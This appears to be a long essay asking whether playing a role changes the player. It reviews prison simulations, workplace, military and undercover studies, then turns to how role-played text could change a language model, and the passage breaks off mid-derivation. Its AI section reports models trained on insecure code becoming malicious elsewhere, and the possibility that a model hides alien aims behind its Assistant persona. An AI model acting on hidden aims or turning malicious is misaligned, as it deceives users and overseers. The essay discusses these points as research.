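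In *Differential benefits of skills training with antisocial youth based on group composition*, Ang and Hughes pooled 38 studies of social skills training for young people with antisocial behaviour and found an average effect of 0.62 at the end of treatment. The benefit was smaller when everyone in the group was antisocial. Rewards may explain the difference, since a boy who practises walking away from a fight is unlikely to get much praise from friends who admire fighters. But the comparison was between different studies, and the boys in the all-antisocial groups may have been more difficult to begin with.

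### Practising a part one doesn't want

Most of these people wanted to change. Daniel would like to be able to say no, so he looks for chances to practise and is pleased when it works. In Margolis and Lyubomirsky's experiment, students who wanted to be more extraverted responded more strongly to the two weeks. If wanting the change is essential, the therapy trials provide little evidence about whether playing a bully would change an actor who hopes to remain kind.

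A 2021 study by Hudson found that people became more conscientious even if they had no wish to. He said that motivation is "largely irrelevant" for this trait as long as people do the tasks, according to Medical Xpress' *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* (2021). He thinks conscientiousness is easy to fake and then to increase through mechanical acts such as tidying a room or keeping a calendar. Motivation did matter for emotions, because people have to want to use the techniques for changing them. The conscientiousness result is the closest these trials come to showing that an unwanted role can have a lasting effect. But hardly anyone objects to being better organised, and a tidy room is rewarding even to people who didn't want to tidy it.

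Students' self-ratings fell about as much in the weeks of acting introverted as they rose in the extraverted weeks. Many students would not have chosen to act introverted, so the small effect on how people describe themselves doesn't seem to require a desirable role. *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states* mentions an experiment in which people who acted neurotic felt worse, so an unpleasant role can affect mood while it lasts.

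None of these researchers had people practise something they disapproved of, such as cruelty or lying, for several weeks and then checked whether they kept doing it. Such an experiment would be hard to get past an ethics committee. Conscripts do spend a long time practising a role that many of them didn't choose, but they also leave home and grow older during that time, which could also change them.

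Marta played the sergeant for six weeks, with repetition, a director's corrections and applause, but she never used his manner on anyone outside the theatre. If rehearsal works as therapists think it does, she should return to the office largely unchanged. The risk of change would come later, if she tried the sergeant's voice on a slow junior colleague and he hurried to obey.

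## What did the prison simulations show about people assigned a role?

Volunteers playing guards in a simulated prison shout at people who are locked in and don't know what will happen next, whereas Marta shouts at an actor who knows his lines. If real power over someone makes a role more likely to change its player, the effect should appear in these simulations.

### Six days in a basement

The best-known simulation is the Stanford prison experiment of August 1971, reported in Haney, Banks and Zimbardo's *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (1973). Seventy-five men answered a newspaper advertisement for a psychological study of "prison life" that paid $15 a day. The experimenters interviewed them, kept the 24 who seemed most stable, mature and law-abiding, and randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. Two prisoners stayed home as standbys and one guard dropped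 out, which left ten prisoners and eleven guards, all college students.

On a Sunday, the Palo Alto police arrested the prisoners at their homes, and an experimenter drove them blindfolded to a corridor under the psychology department. Each prisoner wore a numbered smock with nothing underneath, a chain around one ankle and a nylon stocking on his head. The guards had khaki uniforms, mirrored sunglasses and police batons. They worked in threes on eight-hour shifts and went home afterwards. Philip Zimbardo acted as superintendent, and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, was warden. Haney and colleagues report that they forbade the guards to hit anyone and otherwise told them only to keep a reasonable degree of order.

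The guards lined the prisoners up three times a day to count them. The first counts took about ten minutes, but by the end some lasted hours. The guards cancelled films and reading, and treated sleeping, eating and going to the toilet as privileges that prisoners had to earn. The prisoners rebelled, then set up a grievance committee, and then mostly gave up. The experimenters released five prisoners early, four for crying, rage or acute anxiety and one for a rash they attributed to stress. They had planned to continue for up to two weeks but stopped after six days, which seemed to disappoint most of the guards.

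Two judges who had not been involved scored 25 videotaped incidents. Guards made 61 of the 67 insults and 27 of the 32 threats, and insults were much more frequent in two of the last prisoner counts than in two of the first. Haney and colleagues admit that the cameras tended to record the most dramatic moments, so we can't tell from the tapes how much of an ordinary shift was abusive.

The experimenters concluded that an "intrinsically pathological situation" had made normal people behave cruelly. Random assignment supports part of this, since the men who became guards had been no different, on average, from the men they tormented. But every guard had a title, a uniform, a baton, two colleagues, power over nine or ten people and a briefing from the experimenters. Because the guards all had these things together, the experiment couldn't show which of them mattered.

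### Eleven different guards

Haney and colleagues describe some guards as tough but fair. Others invented new humiliations, and a few hardly used their power. The researchers judged that at least a third had become far more aggressive than anyone would expect in a simulation. On each shift, the most hostile guard took the lead and others copied him. The evening shift gave commands at more than twice the rate of the other two. One guard was upset enough to consider asking to become a prisoner, but he never did. None of the milder guards openly contradicted a crueller one.

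The guards differed from one another more than they should have if the role alone had determined how they behaved. Their personalities might explain the differences, but personality tests taken the day before the simulation did not predict which guards would be cruel. This is weak evidence that character didn't matter, because with only eleven guards, the correlation between a trait and cruelty would have to be about 0.6 to reach statistical significance. The experimenters had also deliberately chosen men who were similar to one another, which they accept made differences in personality harder to detect. Among the prisoners, authoritarianism did seem to matter. More authoritarian men stayed in the simulation longer, with a correlation of 0.90.

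The self-selection that Carnahan and McFarland found among volunteers for a prison study might also help explain why so many of the guards took to their role.

### What the archive revealed

In 2014 Thibault Le Texier, a French social scientist, began looking through Zimbardo's archive for a documentary about the experiment. He later interviewed about half of the participants. His conclusions appeared in a French book in 2018 and in English in 2024, as *Investigating the Stanford Prison Experiment*. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan summarises them in a guest post, Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*

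By this account, the experimenters gave the guards plenty of guidance. At a briefing the day before, they essentially told the guards to make the prisoners miserable. In the following days, a staff member reprimanded several guards for not being dominant enough. Zimbardo said the guards had improvised the prison rules, but the rules were almost identical to ones Jaffe had written months earlier, when he and two classmates ran a mock prison in their dormitory for Zimbardo's seminar. Le Texier accuses Zimbardo of hiding this source for 40 years. The 1973 paper has a footnote thanking Jaffe for having "pre-tested some of the variables", but few readers would have guessed that this referred to the dormitory prison.

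*Doing ill for 'the greater good'*, an In-Mind article by Alex Haslam and other critics of Zimbardo, describes an 18-minute recording of Jaffe talking to John Mark, a reluctant guard. Jaffe complained that Mark wasn't joining in and told him every guard had to be "what we call a tough guard". He said they weren't doing this out of sadism and that the study would help reform American prisons, but Mark kept resisting.

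The recording contradicts the claim that the experimenters left the guards to work out their own behaviour. It is less useful for explaining why other guards were cruel, because Mark, the only guard we hear being pressured, didn't give in. Haslam and his co-authors think the message would have spread from Mark to the other guards. That's plausible, but they concede they don't know how many guards were pressured in this way.

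Jared Bartels tested the briefing almost 50 years later by showing the script to new participants. *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, in Scientific American, reports that they expected Zimbardo to be hostile and oppressive and assumed he would want the same from them as guards. The test resembles the check Orne recommended for demand characteristics. The participants' responses suggest that, before the first prisoner arrived, the original guards knew what sort of behaviour the experimenters hoped for, although some of Bartels's participants may have recognised the experiment and known how it ended.

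Some of the Stanford participants have also said they were acting. One of the harshest guards, a drama student, put on a Texas accent and later called his behaviour a performance for the camera. A prisoner whose breakdown appears in the results said he had faked it, by screaming and threatening suicide, after the staff told him he couldn't leave. His story also weakens an argument in the 1973 paper. Haney and colleagues were amazed that prisoners who had offered to give up their pay in return for release went quietly back to their cells when they could have quit. Their obedience is much less surprising if the staff had told them they couldn't quit.

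The drama student's explanation calls for more caution, because anyone filmed abusing people has a good reason to say afterwards that he was pretending. It also excuses less than it seems to, because the Stanford prisoners, unlike the actor Marta shouts at, really lost sleep and were humiliated. Most of the guards told the experimenters they had been "just playing the role" of a tough guard, but none of them doubted that the prisoners' distress was real. One admitted hitting a prisoner on the chin with his baton.

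### Zimbardo and Haney's defence

Zimbardo denied in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo* that he had claimed guards always or even usually behave like this. He called the experiment a "cautionary tale" about what "social roles and external pressures" can do to people. Haney (2018), who went on to study real prisons, wrote that he had repeatedly seen its basic lessons confirmed there. That September, both men signed a joint statement with Haslam and Stephen Reicher, published in The Psychologist, which called the Stanford experiment and the critics' own prison study valid. Le Texier, who was not part of that agreement, answered Zimbardo and Haney in *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020). The journal American Psychologist rejected the paper, partly because its editors thought it added little to his original article.

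In his statement, Zimbardo defends a weaker claim than the one he made in 1973. A warden who tells a guard to toughen up is an external pressure, so the recording is compatible with the cautionary tale. But the 1973 paper said that guards received "only minimal guidelines" so that their behaviour would reflect more than an ability to follow instructions, and the recording undermines that stronger claim. Haney's experience of real prisons doesn't restore support for it, because real guards have training, orders and older colleagues, any of which could make them harsh.

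Haney and colleagues gave a better defence in the original paper, where they reported that harassment was often worse in places without recording equipment, such as on the way to the toilet. Early one morning, a guard who thought he was alone paced the corridor, pounding his baton into his palm while the prisoners slept. Another kept a man in a tiny unlit closet for longer than the guards' own rules allowed, and tried to hide it from the experimenters because he thought they were too soft. A guard who was cruel only to please the experimenters or the cameras would have had no reason to hide extra cruelty from them.

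There is good evidence against the suggestion that every guard was merely performing, though it relies on a few incidents reported by the experimenters themselves. It doesn't rule out the criticism of the briefing, because the staff may have started the harassment and some guards may then have continued it for their own reasons.

### Should the paper be retracted?

Le Texier and the journalist Ben Blum have called for textbooks to drop the experiment. Haslam and his co-authors disagreed. They considered Zimbardo's explanation untenable but didn't want to discard a study in which some ordinary men had undeniably behaved very badly.

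The argument revived after Zimbardo died in October 2024. In a Retraction Watch post, Brannigan called an official retraction desirable but redundant, and also impossible because the journal closed in 1978. He would settle for more responsible textbooks. One reader replied that students who look up the original should see that it is unreliable. Another objected that a retraction notice explains nothing, and that people learn more from a flawed study when it remains available alongside the criticism.

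The second reader has the better case, partly because the criticism also needs checking. The 1973 paper reports several significance tests, although Brannigan lists their absence among Le Texier's complaints. These tests mostly show that guards insulted and threatened prisoners more than prisoners did guards, which nobody disputes. The lack of a control group, which Brannigan also lists, is the serious fault, because the experimenters never compared their guards with others who had heard a gentler briefing.

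### The same cells under three regimes

A few years later, an Australian team ran that comparison in a prison they built in a basement at the University of New South Wales (Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams, *The Effects of Three Experimental Prison Environments*, 1979). They recruited 60 men with full-time jobs, including teachers, labourers and a barman, and randomly divided them into six groups of six prisoners and four officers. They tested each of the three regimes on two groups, and each group spent four days in the prison.

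The three regimes had the same daily routine and cells, and differed mainly in a two-hour training session for the officers. Officers in the *standard custodial* regime received a shortened version of real Australian prison training, which stressed security, and they called prisoners by number. The training for the *individualised custodial* regime also stressed security, but included instructions to let prisoners keep their self-respect and to call them "Mr". Officers in the *participatory* regime learned to involve prisoners in decisions about rules and activities.

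| Result | Standard custodial | Individualised custodial | Participatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility of exchanges, from 1 to 11 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Exchanges in which officers simply gave orders | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Incident reports by officers | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time spent on an ordered search | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The raters worked from written transcripts with the identifying details removed. They had to spread the exchanges fairly evenly over the eleven categories, so a score of 9.2 means that an exchange was hostile compared with the others, but it is a poor guide to how hostile it was in absolute terms. People locked up together also influence one another, so it's safer to treat the sample as two prisons per regime than as 20 men. But the two prisons under each regime closely resembled each other, and the gaps between regimes were large.

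Lovibond and colleagues concluded that Zimbardo was right, because the regime mattered more than the personalities of the people in it. Their results can also support his critics, because all 24 officers had the same title and similar powers, and they "did precisely what was asked of them". In the participatory groups, this meant getting along with the prisoners so well that some of the men called the prison their commune. When a prison psychologist walked in unannounced, both officers and prisoners resented the intrusion.

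The standard custodial groups are harder for the critics to explain. The rules forbade harassment, and the superintendent twice told officers to ease off, the opposite of what Jaffe told Mark. Hostility developed anyway, though nothing as extreme as at Stanford. Prisoners caused some of it. A few spent most of their time thinking of ways to belittle and frustrate the officers, and one climbed out through a manhole in the lavatory and nearly hit an officer with a lump of concrete. A guard's conduct evidently depends on how his prisoners behave as well as on his role.

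The Australian study also makes it unlikely that selection alone explains the cruelty at Stanford. Its advertisements mentioned imprisonment too, and may have attracted the same kind of volunteer, yet the men in the participatory groups were peaceful. But these men were older than the Stanford students and had jobs, so they may have been less aggressive to begin with.

### Guards who were told nothing

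Zimbardo attributes the guards' behavior to conformity to a role. Everyone knows roughly how prison guards are supposed to behave, and a uniform and power over others are enough to make people behave that way. If so, guards should become harsh without being told or encouraged to.

If guards are instead *complying with the experimenters*, a guard who is told nothing should do no more than the job requires, unless he picks up some other hint. But hints are hard to avoid. Even without a briefing, a Stanford guard could have guessed at what the study was about from his baton, his mirrored glasses and an advertisement about prison life.

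Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, propose that people become cruel through *identification with a leader and a cause*. On this view, a leader persuades them that they belong to the same group, that the group's cause is worthy and that cruelty is necessary to achieve it. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, had already applied the idea to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. If the idea is right, a guard who is told nothing should stay mild until someone, possibly another guard, persuades him. A guard who identifies with the cause should also carry on when nobody is checking, unlike one who merely complies.

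Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel find this kind of leadership in the recording of Jaffe, who used words such as "we" and "us" 57 times, about once every 30 words. But Jaffe didn't always use "we" to include Mark. When he told Mark that "we noticed" he wasn't lending a hand, Jaffe was speaking for the staff, who were disappointed in him. Mark also heard about the group, the noble cause and the need for toughness, and still refused. The theory can explain his refusal if he didn't identify with the staff, but Haney and colleagues report no measure of how much any guard did. Without one, the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well.

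Reicher and Haslam (2006) ran the BBC prison study for television and deliberately did not tell the guards how to behave, which makes the study the closest test of how guards act without instructions. According to In-Mind, the guards were very unwilling to impose discipline and gradually lost control of the prisoners, and the system collapsed. A regime like Stanford's became a threat only later, when a participant who promised to restore law and order gained a following among a new set of guards.

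This counts against the idea that people naturally slip into the role of a brutal guard. Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television, and he had a point, because men who expect millions of viewers have a strong reason not to look like bullies. The later episode fits identification better than compliance, because the experimenters hadn't asked anybody to take over. But order in the prison had just broken down, and the new guards may simply have wanted to restore it.

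The three studies ran eight prisons between them, and in only one did the experimenters deliberately leave the guards without directions. That is a small sample, but the Australian comparison is good evidence that what people are told about a role strongly affects how they perform it. The BBC study suggests that the title of guard isn't enough to make people cruel. Identification best explains why some guards went further than anyone had asked, such as the one who hid a prisoner's punishment from the experimenters, though he would have to have been loyal to the other guards rather than to the staff. Identification is also the least tested of the three explanations, because none of the studies randomly varied whether guards heard an appeal to a cause.

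### After the prisoners were free

The guards' behaviour in the corridor was role enactment. To find out whether the role had changed them, the experimenters would have had to measure how they behaved elsewhere. This would have been unusually easy at Stanford, because the guards spent 16 hours a day living their normal lives away from the prison. A few telephone calls to their flatmates or girlfriends might have shown whether they had become more domineering at home, but Haney and colleagues report no such checks. They do note that the guards grew more aggressive from one shift to the next despite this time away, but that shows only that the behaviour returned when the guards went back to the same corridor and the same colleagues.

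Haney and colleagues gave the personality tests only before the experiment, so the results can't show whether a week as a guard made anyone more authoritarian. They asked about mood again just after announcing that the study was over. The former prisoners, including those who had left early in distress, were back to their usual selves, but the paper doesn't give the equivalent result for guards. About a month later, the participants filled in questionnaires about the experience. The researchers report in one sentence that, over the following year, the harm proved temporary and the personal benefits lasted, but they give no figures and don't explain what they measured. If the guards had become crueller, this follow-up could easily have missed it.

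Lovibond and colleagues list "inappropriate carry-over of role behaviors" among the features their standard custodial groups shared with the Stanford experiment. Their best example is an officer who seemed about to quit. On the last night, the experimenters took him and a colleague aside, gave them beer, showed them tapes of themselves and told them that for them the experiment was over. They asked both men to come back in the morning and pretend to continue for the prisoners' sake. The next day, when the officer was alone with the superintendent, he stood to attention and called him "Sir".

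The superintendent was amazed, but he had asked the officer to keep playing the part, and the simulated prison was still running outside the door. There would have been stronger evidence that the role had changed the officer if he had stood to attention when he met the superintendent in the street a week later.

Some feelings outlasted the role, at least for an hour or two. When everyone sat down for drinks after the four-day simulation, standard custodial officers were still angry with the superintendent for siding with the prisoners. But being angry with one man over one decision isn't a change of character, and Lovibond and colleagues report no later contact with the officers.

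## Do roles held for months or years change people?

Someone in a simulated prison plays a guard for a few days, but a real guard may do the job for thirty years. A real role also brings a salary, a chance of promotion, colleagues who see the work the same way, and a risk that people get hurt if it goes wrong. A prison officer who grows harsher over ten years may have made harshness a habit by practising it. She may also have learned which prisoners carry blades, or found that strict officers get promoted.

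Starting work seems to go with some change in personality. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, combined seven long-running surveys with 196,256 participants and found that a new job predicted increases in conscientiousness and emotional stability. *Life events and personality change*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that the effects of life events were fairly small but larger for events in work than in love, and that a first job had one of the strongest effects. But the job may not cause the change, because a young person who is already becoming more organised will find it easier to get a first job.

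### Workers who became foremen or stewards

Seymour Lieberman's *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956) describes a better test, in a factory in the American Midwest. In autumn 1951, Lieberman surveyed 2,354 workers about the company and their union. Over the following months, management promoted 23 of them to foreman, and 35 others became union stewards, who represent their workmates in disputes with management. Late in 1952, he surveyed both groups again, along with similar workers who had stayed in their old jobs.

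In 1951, the workers who would become foremen and those who would become stewards had similar attitudes. A year later, the foremen had a higher opinion of the company and a lower opinion of the union, while the stewards had become more pro-union. The foremen changed more. Their new job was full-time and took them out of the workforce they now supervised, whereas stewards kept their ordinary jobs and did union work for part of the week.

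Some foremen then lost their promotions in a recession, and some stewards stepped down or lost elections. By 1954, Lieberman could compare 12 current foremen with eight who were back on the shop floor, and six current stewards with 14 former ones. The former foremen had mostly returned to the attitudes they held before their promotion. The former stewards' attitudes reverted less consistently, but they had also changed less in the first place.

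In a group of eight, one person changing his mind moves the result by 12.5 percentage points. Promotions and demotions also weren't random, and a man who has just lost a promotion may think less of management for that reason alone. Still, attitudes changed with the job in both directions, which is hard to explain if the company had simply promoted people who were already coming to favour management.

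Lieberman suggested that foremen adopt the outlook of the managers they now work with, and also that people need attitudes that fit what they do all day. Only the second explanation attributes the change to playing the role itself, and his data can't separate the two. Lieberman also asked people how good the company was as a place to work, and it may have been better for a foreman, then worse again if he lost the promotion. The men's answers may therefore partly reflect a real change in their jobs rather than in themselves.

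### Nine months in the army

Military service is a more promising place to look for changes in character, since armies try to change how recruits behave. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012) followed young German men from their last year of school. The men could refuse military service and do civilian service instead. Those who chose the army were already less agreeable (less warm and considerate), less anxious and less open to new experiences than those who chose civilian service.

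To separate this selection from the effect of serving, the researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar beforehand (Fradera, 2012, *Be all you can be*). The soldiers did three months of training and six months on a post. Two years after the first test, both groups had become more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic, so when parents credit the army with making their son more mature, they may only be seeing the effect of age.

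The groups differed on one trait, agreeableness, which rose by 0.32 standard deviations among the civilians and by 0.21 among the soldiers. Five years after training, when the soldiers were at university or in work, they were still less agreeable than the civilians.

The gap lasted a long time, but it is small, and it isn't clear that soldiering caused it. The civilians also had a role, community service, and months of looking after other people might have made them more considerate. Jackson and colleagues accept that the soldiers may have missed an experience that makes people kinder, rather than had one that held them back. Matching also can't account for differences that nobody measured. A man who refuses to carry a gun may have convictions that would have made him gentler over the next few years whatever he did.

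*Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland* (Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn) found a different pattern. It compared 1,191 soldiers with 441 civilians, weighting the groups to make them more alike. Over 18 weeks of basic training, the soldiers gained more in extraversion, conscientiousness, emotional stability and self-esteem than the civilians did. Soldiers who had wanted to change their personalities did not gain more than the rest, so wanting to change may matter less in military training than in therapy.

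Heitz and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how they changed after training, so the soldiers' lead did not visibly shrink. If recruits had called themselves organised only because barracks routine made them act that way, their scores should have dropped once they went home. But only 288 of the original 1,632 participants remained in the smallest of the four surveys, so the study could easily have missed a partial reversal.

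### Conscripts chosen by lottery

Argentina drafted young men by lottery for most of the twentieth century, which removes most of the selection problem. Each year, officials held a public draw that assigned a number from 1 to 1,000 to every combination of the last three digits on a man's identity card. Men with numbers above a cut-off had to serve for one year, or two in the navy, if they passed the medical and mental examinations.

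Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, surveyed 1,133 men online in 2018, more than twenty years after the last conscripts went home. The invitation didn't mention the army. The researchers compared men according to the draw, whether or not they had served, because some men with high numbers got out of it and a few with low numbers volunteered. A high number raised the chance of serving by almost 40 percentage points, so in its simplest form the calculation is

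effect of serving = (average for high numbers − average for low numbers) / 0.4

This estimates the effect of service on men who served only because of their number. The largest estimated effects were on beliefs. The baselines below are calculated from the percentage increases that the researchers report.

| Belief | Men with low numbers who agreed | Estimated effect of serving |
|---|---|---|
| Coups against elected governments can be justified | about 7% | +18 points |
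| People should have the right to bear arms | about 16% | +15 points |
| Military service should be compulsory | about 44% | +17 points |

Personality changed less. Conscripts scored about 7 percent lower on tolerance and about 10 percent higher on belligerence than men with low draft numbers. Their scores were closer to a military outlook on all ten measures, and six of the differences were statistically significant.

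The lottery itself might have changed people's views, since a bad number can make an 18-year-old furious with the government. The men born in 1976 help test this, because they went through the lottery but didn't serve, as Argentina abolished conscription just afterward. Among them, the men who would have had to serve held much the same views as the others. This suggests that the lottery alone didn't change people's views, although the 1976 group is only one birth year out of nineteen.

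A bigger worry is that only 6 percent of the men invited completed the survey. High and low draft numbers were about as common in the sample as in the population, so the draft doesn't seem to have affected who replied, but men with little schooling were under-represented. The size of the effects also calls for caution, because dividing by 0.4 turns a raw gap of about seven points into 18 and enlarges any error by the same factor.

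Criminal records also provide evidence that doesn't depend on what men say about themselves. A 2011 study by Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky, cited by Ertola Navajas and colleagues, used the same lottery and found that conscription made men more likely to acquire a criminal record as adults. This might be due to a taste for violence or to losing a year of work or study at 18.

These results are the best evidence that a role people didn't choose can still affect them decades later. They are much weaker evidence that playing the soldier caused the change. Conscripts spent three months learning drill and military norms, then joined units where their duties weren't always military. Throughout their service they also lived among soldiers and heard officers explain how the country ought to work, which could also explain the change. If practice were the main cause, sailors should have changed more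 than other conscripts because they served twice as long. The researchers found no significant difference, but they had few sailors to compare, and they say the lottery cannot show how service changed people.

It's also puzzling that the conscripts' views lasted when the foremen's did not. Age may be part of the reason. The conscripts were 18, and research that Ertola Navajas and colleagues cite suggests that experiences in early adulthood have unusually lasting effects on beliefs. The questions also differed. A foreman's opinion of his employer depends on how the employer treats him now, while a former conscript's opinion about coups can go unchallenged for thirty years.

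### The same uniform in different company

If the people around recruits change them, recruits who do the same job among different people should change differently. Two experiments described by Ertola Navajas and colleagues show this. In Norway, Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth found that male soldiers became more egalitarian about gender when the army randomly assigned them to work with women. At the United States Air Force Academy, Carrell, Hoekstra and West found that white cadets were more likely to choose a black roommate if the academy had randomly given them one in their first year. The second experiment measured a choice about whom to live with, which is harder to dismiss than an answer on a questionnaire.

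All of these men were soldiers with roughly the same duties, so their roles can't explain why their attitudes differed. A study that compares soldiers with civilians may therefore be measuring the effect of living in barracks as much as that of the job. The Norwegian change didn't last. In the version of the paper published in 2021, the men's attitudes had converged with the other soldiers' six months after the mixed teams ended. Lieberman's foremen also changed back after they returned to their old workmates.

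### Does suffering for a group create loyalty to it?

Dissonance theory offers another reason a hard role might change someone. A recruit who has crawled through mud for months can avoid feeling foolish by deciding that the army is worth it. Psychologists call this *effort justification*. A JoVE textbook page describes the classic evidence, a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills in which students volunteered to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. Those who went through a harsher initiation liked the group more.

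American fraternities haze new members with humiliations and ordeals that can last for weeks. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* cites research that followed fraternity members over time and found that hazing did not predict greater solidarity. The hazing was not randomly assigned, but the most likely bias strengthens the result, because students who resent being hazed can quit, which should make those who remain look more loyal.

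In *Going to College and Unpacking Hazing*, Keating, Pomerantz and colleagues argue that initiations teach the skills and attitudes a group needs and reinforce its hierarchy. They asked 269 undergraduates about their initiations. Athletes reported more pain and physical challenge, while members of fraternities and sororities reported more embarrassment and breaking of social rules. If the researchers are right, hazing would teach new members their place in the group whether or not it made them like the other members.

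The commentary's claim that conscripts don't justify what they went through may not hold for the Argentine men, because serving made them more likely to think that others should have to serve. The simpler explanation, though, is that they took on some of the army's outlook, including its support for compulsory service. Effort justification could also explain that support, since a man may prefer to believe that the year wasn't wasted, but it wouldn't explain the men's approval of coups and private guns, which doesn't make a year in the barracks seem more worthwhile.

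### Officers who live under a false name

Soldiers and foremen actually hold the roles they perform. Undercover police officers are more like Marta because they play someone they know they are not, although the people around them don't know it is an act. Girodo (1985), in *Health and legal issues in undercover narcotics investigations*, described psychological disturbances among such officers but dismissed the popular idea that they develop multiple personalities.

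He later studied a milder problem, in which the false identity comes back when the officer doesn't want it. Girodo, Deck and Morrison (2002), in *Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents*, questioned 48 federal police officers doing three weeks of undercover field exercises. Half trained as operators, who play a false character, and half as coverpersons, who only conceal who they are. Officers reported whether their false identity had appeared outside the exercises, and whether they had seen this happen to colleagues.

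Some officers did report it, and their colleagues' observations tended to agree with these reports. It was more common among officers who scored high on a dissociation questionnaire and those who had changed their appearance. Colleagues also saw more of it in officers who had used imagination exercises to picture their undercover selves and kept using them in the field. This fits the experiments in which merely imagining another person changed how people saw themselves.

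Operators did most of the acting, so the researchers expected them to have more trouble than coverpersons, but the operators did not. This counts a little against the idea that acting out a character makes it return. However, with 24 officers in each group, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was large, about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

The study has other weaknesses. One class of officers used hypnosis to visualise an "alter self", so when they were asked whether that self had reappeared, they could have guessed what the experimenters had in mind. The colleagues who observed them were on the same course and could have guessed it too. Every officer was also hiding his identity in some way, so the study can't show how often police trainees in general catch themselves behaving like somebody else.

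Three weeks of exercises also leave out most of what makes undercover work hard. An officer who spends a year among drug dealers is frightened and away from his family, and his only friends may be the people he will arrest. If he comes home drinking and short-tempered, the role is only one possible cause. If he still answers to his false name at home, he has kept a habit, but that is weak evidence that he has become more willing to sell drugs.

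## By what route could a language model be changed by its own role-played text?

Role-played text can change a language model, but only if someone trains the model on it. The change then depends on how they choose the text and which instructions they leave in front of it. Without that training, a chatbot that plays a villain for an hour with one user starts the next user's conversation unaffected by the role, whereas an undercover officer goes home with the same brain they used for three weeks to pretend to be someone else.

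### Writing text and training on it

A language model predicts the next word of a text. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.3, "floor" 0.05 and "parliament" almost zero. To write, the software draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and has the model predict the next one. (Models work with *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks.) The *context* is the text the model predicts from, including what it has just written. The *weights* are the numbers inside the model, often billions, that determine the probabilities it gives after each context.

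Developers begin with *pre-training*, in which they adjust the model's weights so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that come next in an enormous collection of human writing. This produces a *base model*, which can continue any text but isn't yet a reliable assistant. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further, using chosen examples or rewards. Training on examples makes the example answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to the online textbook RLHF Book, the early recipe for chatbots used both methods. Developers fine-tuned a model on examples, trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then used the second model to score the first one's answers during reinforcement learning.

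Generating text doesn't change a model's weights. When a chatbot plays a villain, the villain's lines stay in the context and make more such lines likely, because villainous lines tend to follow one another in human writing. Similarly, an actor who fills in a questionnaire while still in costume may answer under the influence of the role. The effect on the chatbot ends with the conversation, unless the software saves the text and adds it to later ones. *RAG Collapse* (2026) likewise distinguishes systems that retrieve their own writing from systems that train on it. Deleting the saved text would undo the influence of retrieval. Training changes the weights, and because that change persists across conversations, it is the closest thing a model has to a lasting disposition.

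### Is there a player behind the part?

A chatbot's context usually starts with text, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's replies as role-play and compares the model to an improviser rather than to an actor who has studied a part.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's characters to the object in a game of twenty questions. The person answering picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that keeps no hidden notes doesn't pick an object, and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot may name a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a kettle, which fits the earlier answers equally well. They think the model likewise never settles on a character, and each line it writes rules out some of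 the characters it might have been playing. They conclude that a base model has no true voice and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down".

On this view, no part of the model corresponds to Marta at home, so there is no self behind the role for it to change. Playing a role could still change which characters the model tends to play when nobody has asked for one. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they said it was unclear how well their account would apply to models trained with reinforcement learning.

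Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, extend the idea to models that have had this further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the Assistant is the nearest equivalent of Marta's everyday self. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers some support, reporting that base models already represented emotions internally as clearly as the finished chatbots did.

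Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The model may be a simulator with no aims of its own, like an operating system running a program. It may instead have alien aims and use the Assistant to hide them. Or another human-like character may be playing the Assistant and could let its own aims affect what the Assistant says, as an actor playing Hamlet could add a plea for higher actors' pay.

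In the forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite evidence just as well. Its supporters point out that models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious in other conversations, as a malicious programmer would be. The reader said that if the models had stayed pleasant, supporters could have replied that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. A co-author of the post answered that the code looked deliberately sabotaged. The reader wasn't persuaded, but admitted that another result was harder to explain either way: training on archaic bird names made a model write as if it were the nineteenth century. The objection is a good reason to prefer predictions that researchers make before they see the results.

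The other objection is that reinforcement learning may produce behaviour that belongs to no character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models, but points out that a model needs no personality to learn to propose an answer, write "wait", propose another and choose the better one. With enough such training, a model might end up unlike any character in its training text.

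### Why a model's own unselected text teaches it nothing on average

Under one condition, training a language model on role-played text does not, on average, make it more like the role, whether or not models simulate characters.

Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the model answers prompt *x* with text *y*. When a developer trains on that answer, each weight moves in the direction that raises log π(*y*|*x*). The *gradient*, written ∇ log π(*y*|*x*), gives the direction and strength of the push on every weight. To get the average push when the answers come from the model itself, multiply the gradient for each possible answer by the probability of that answer, and add them all up:

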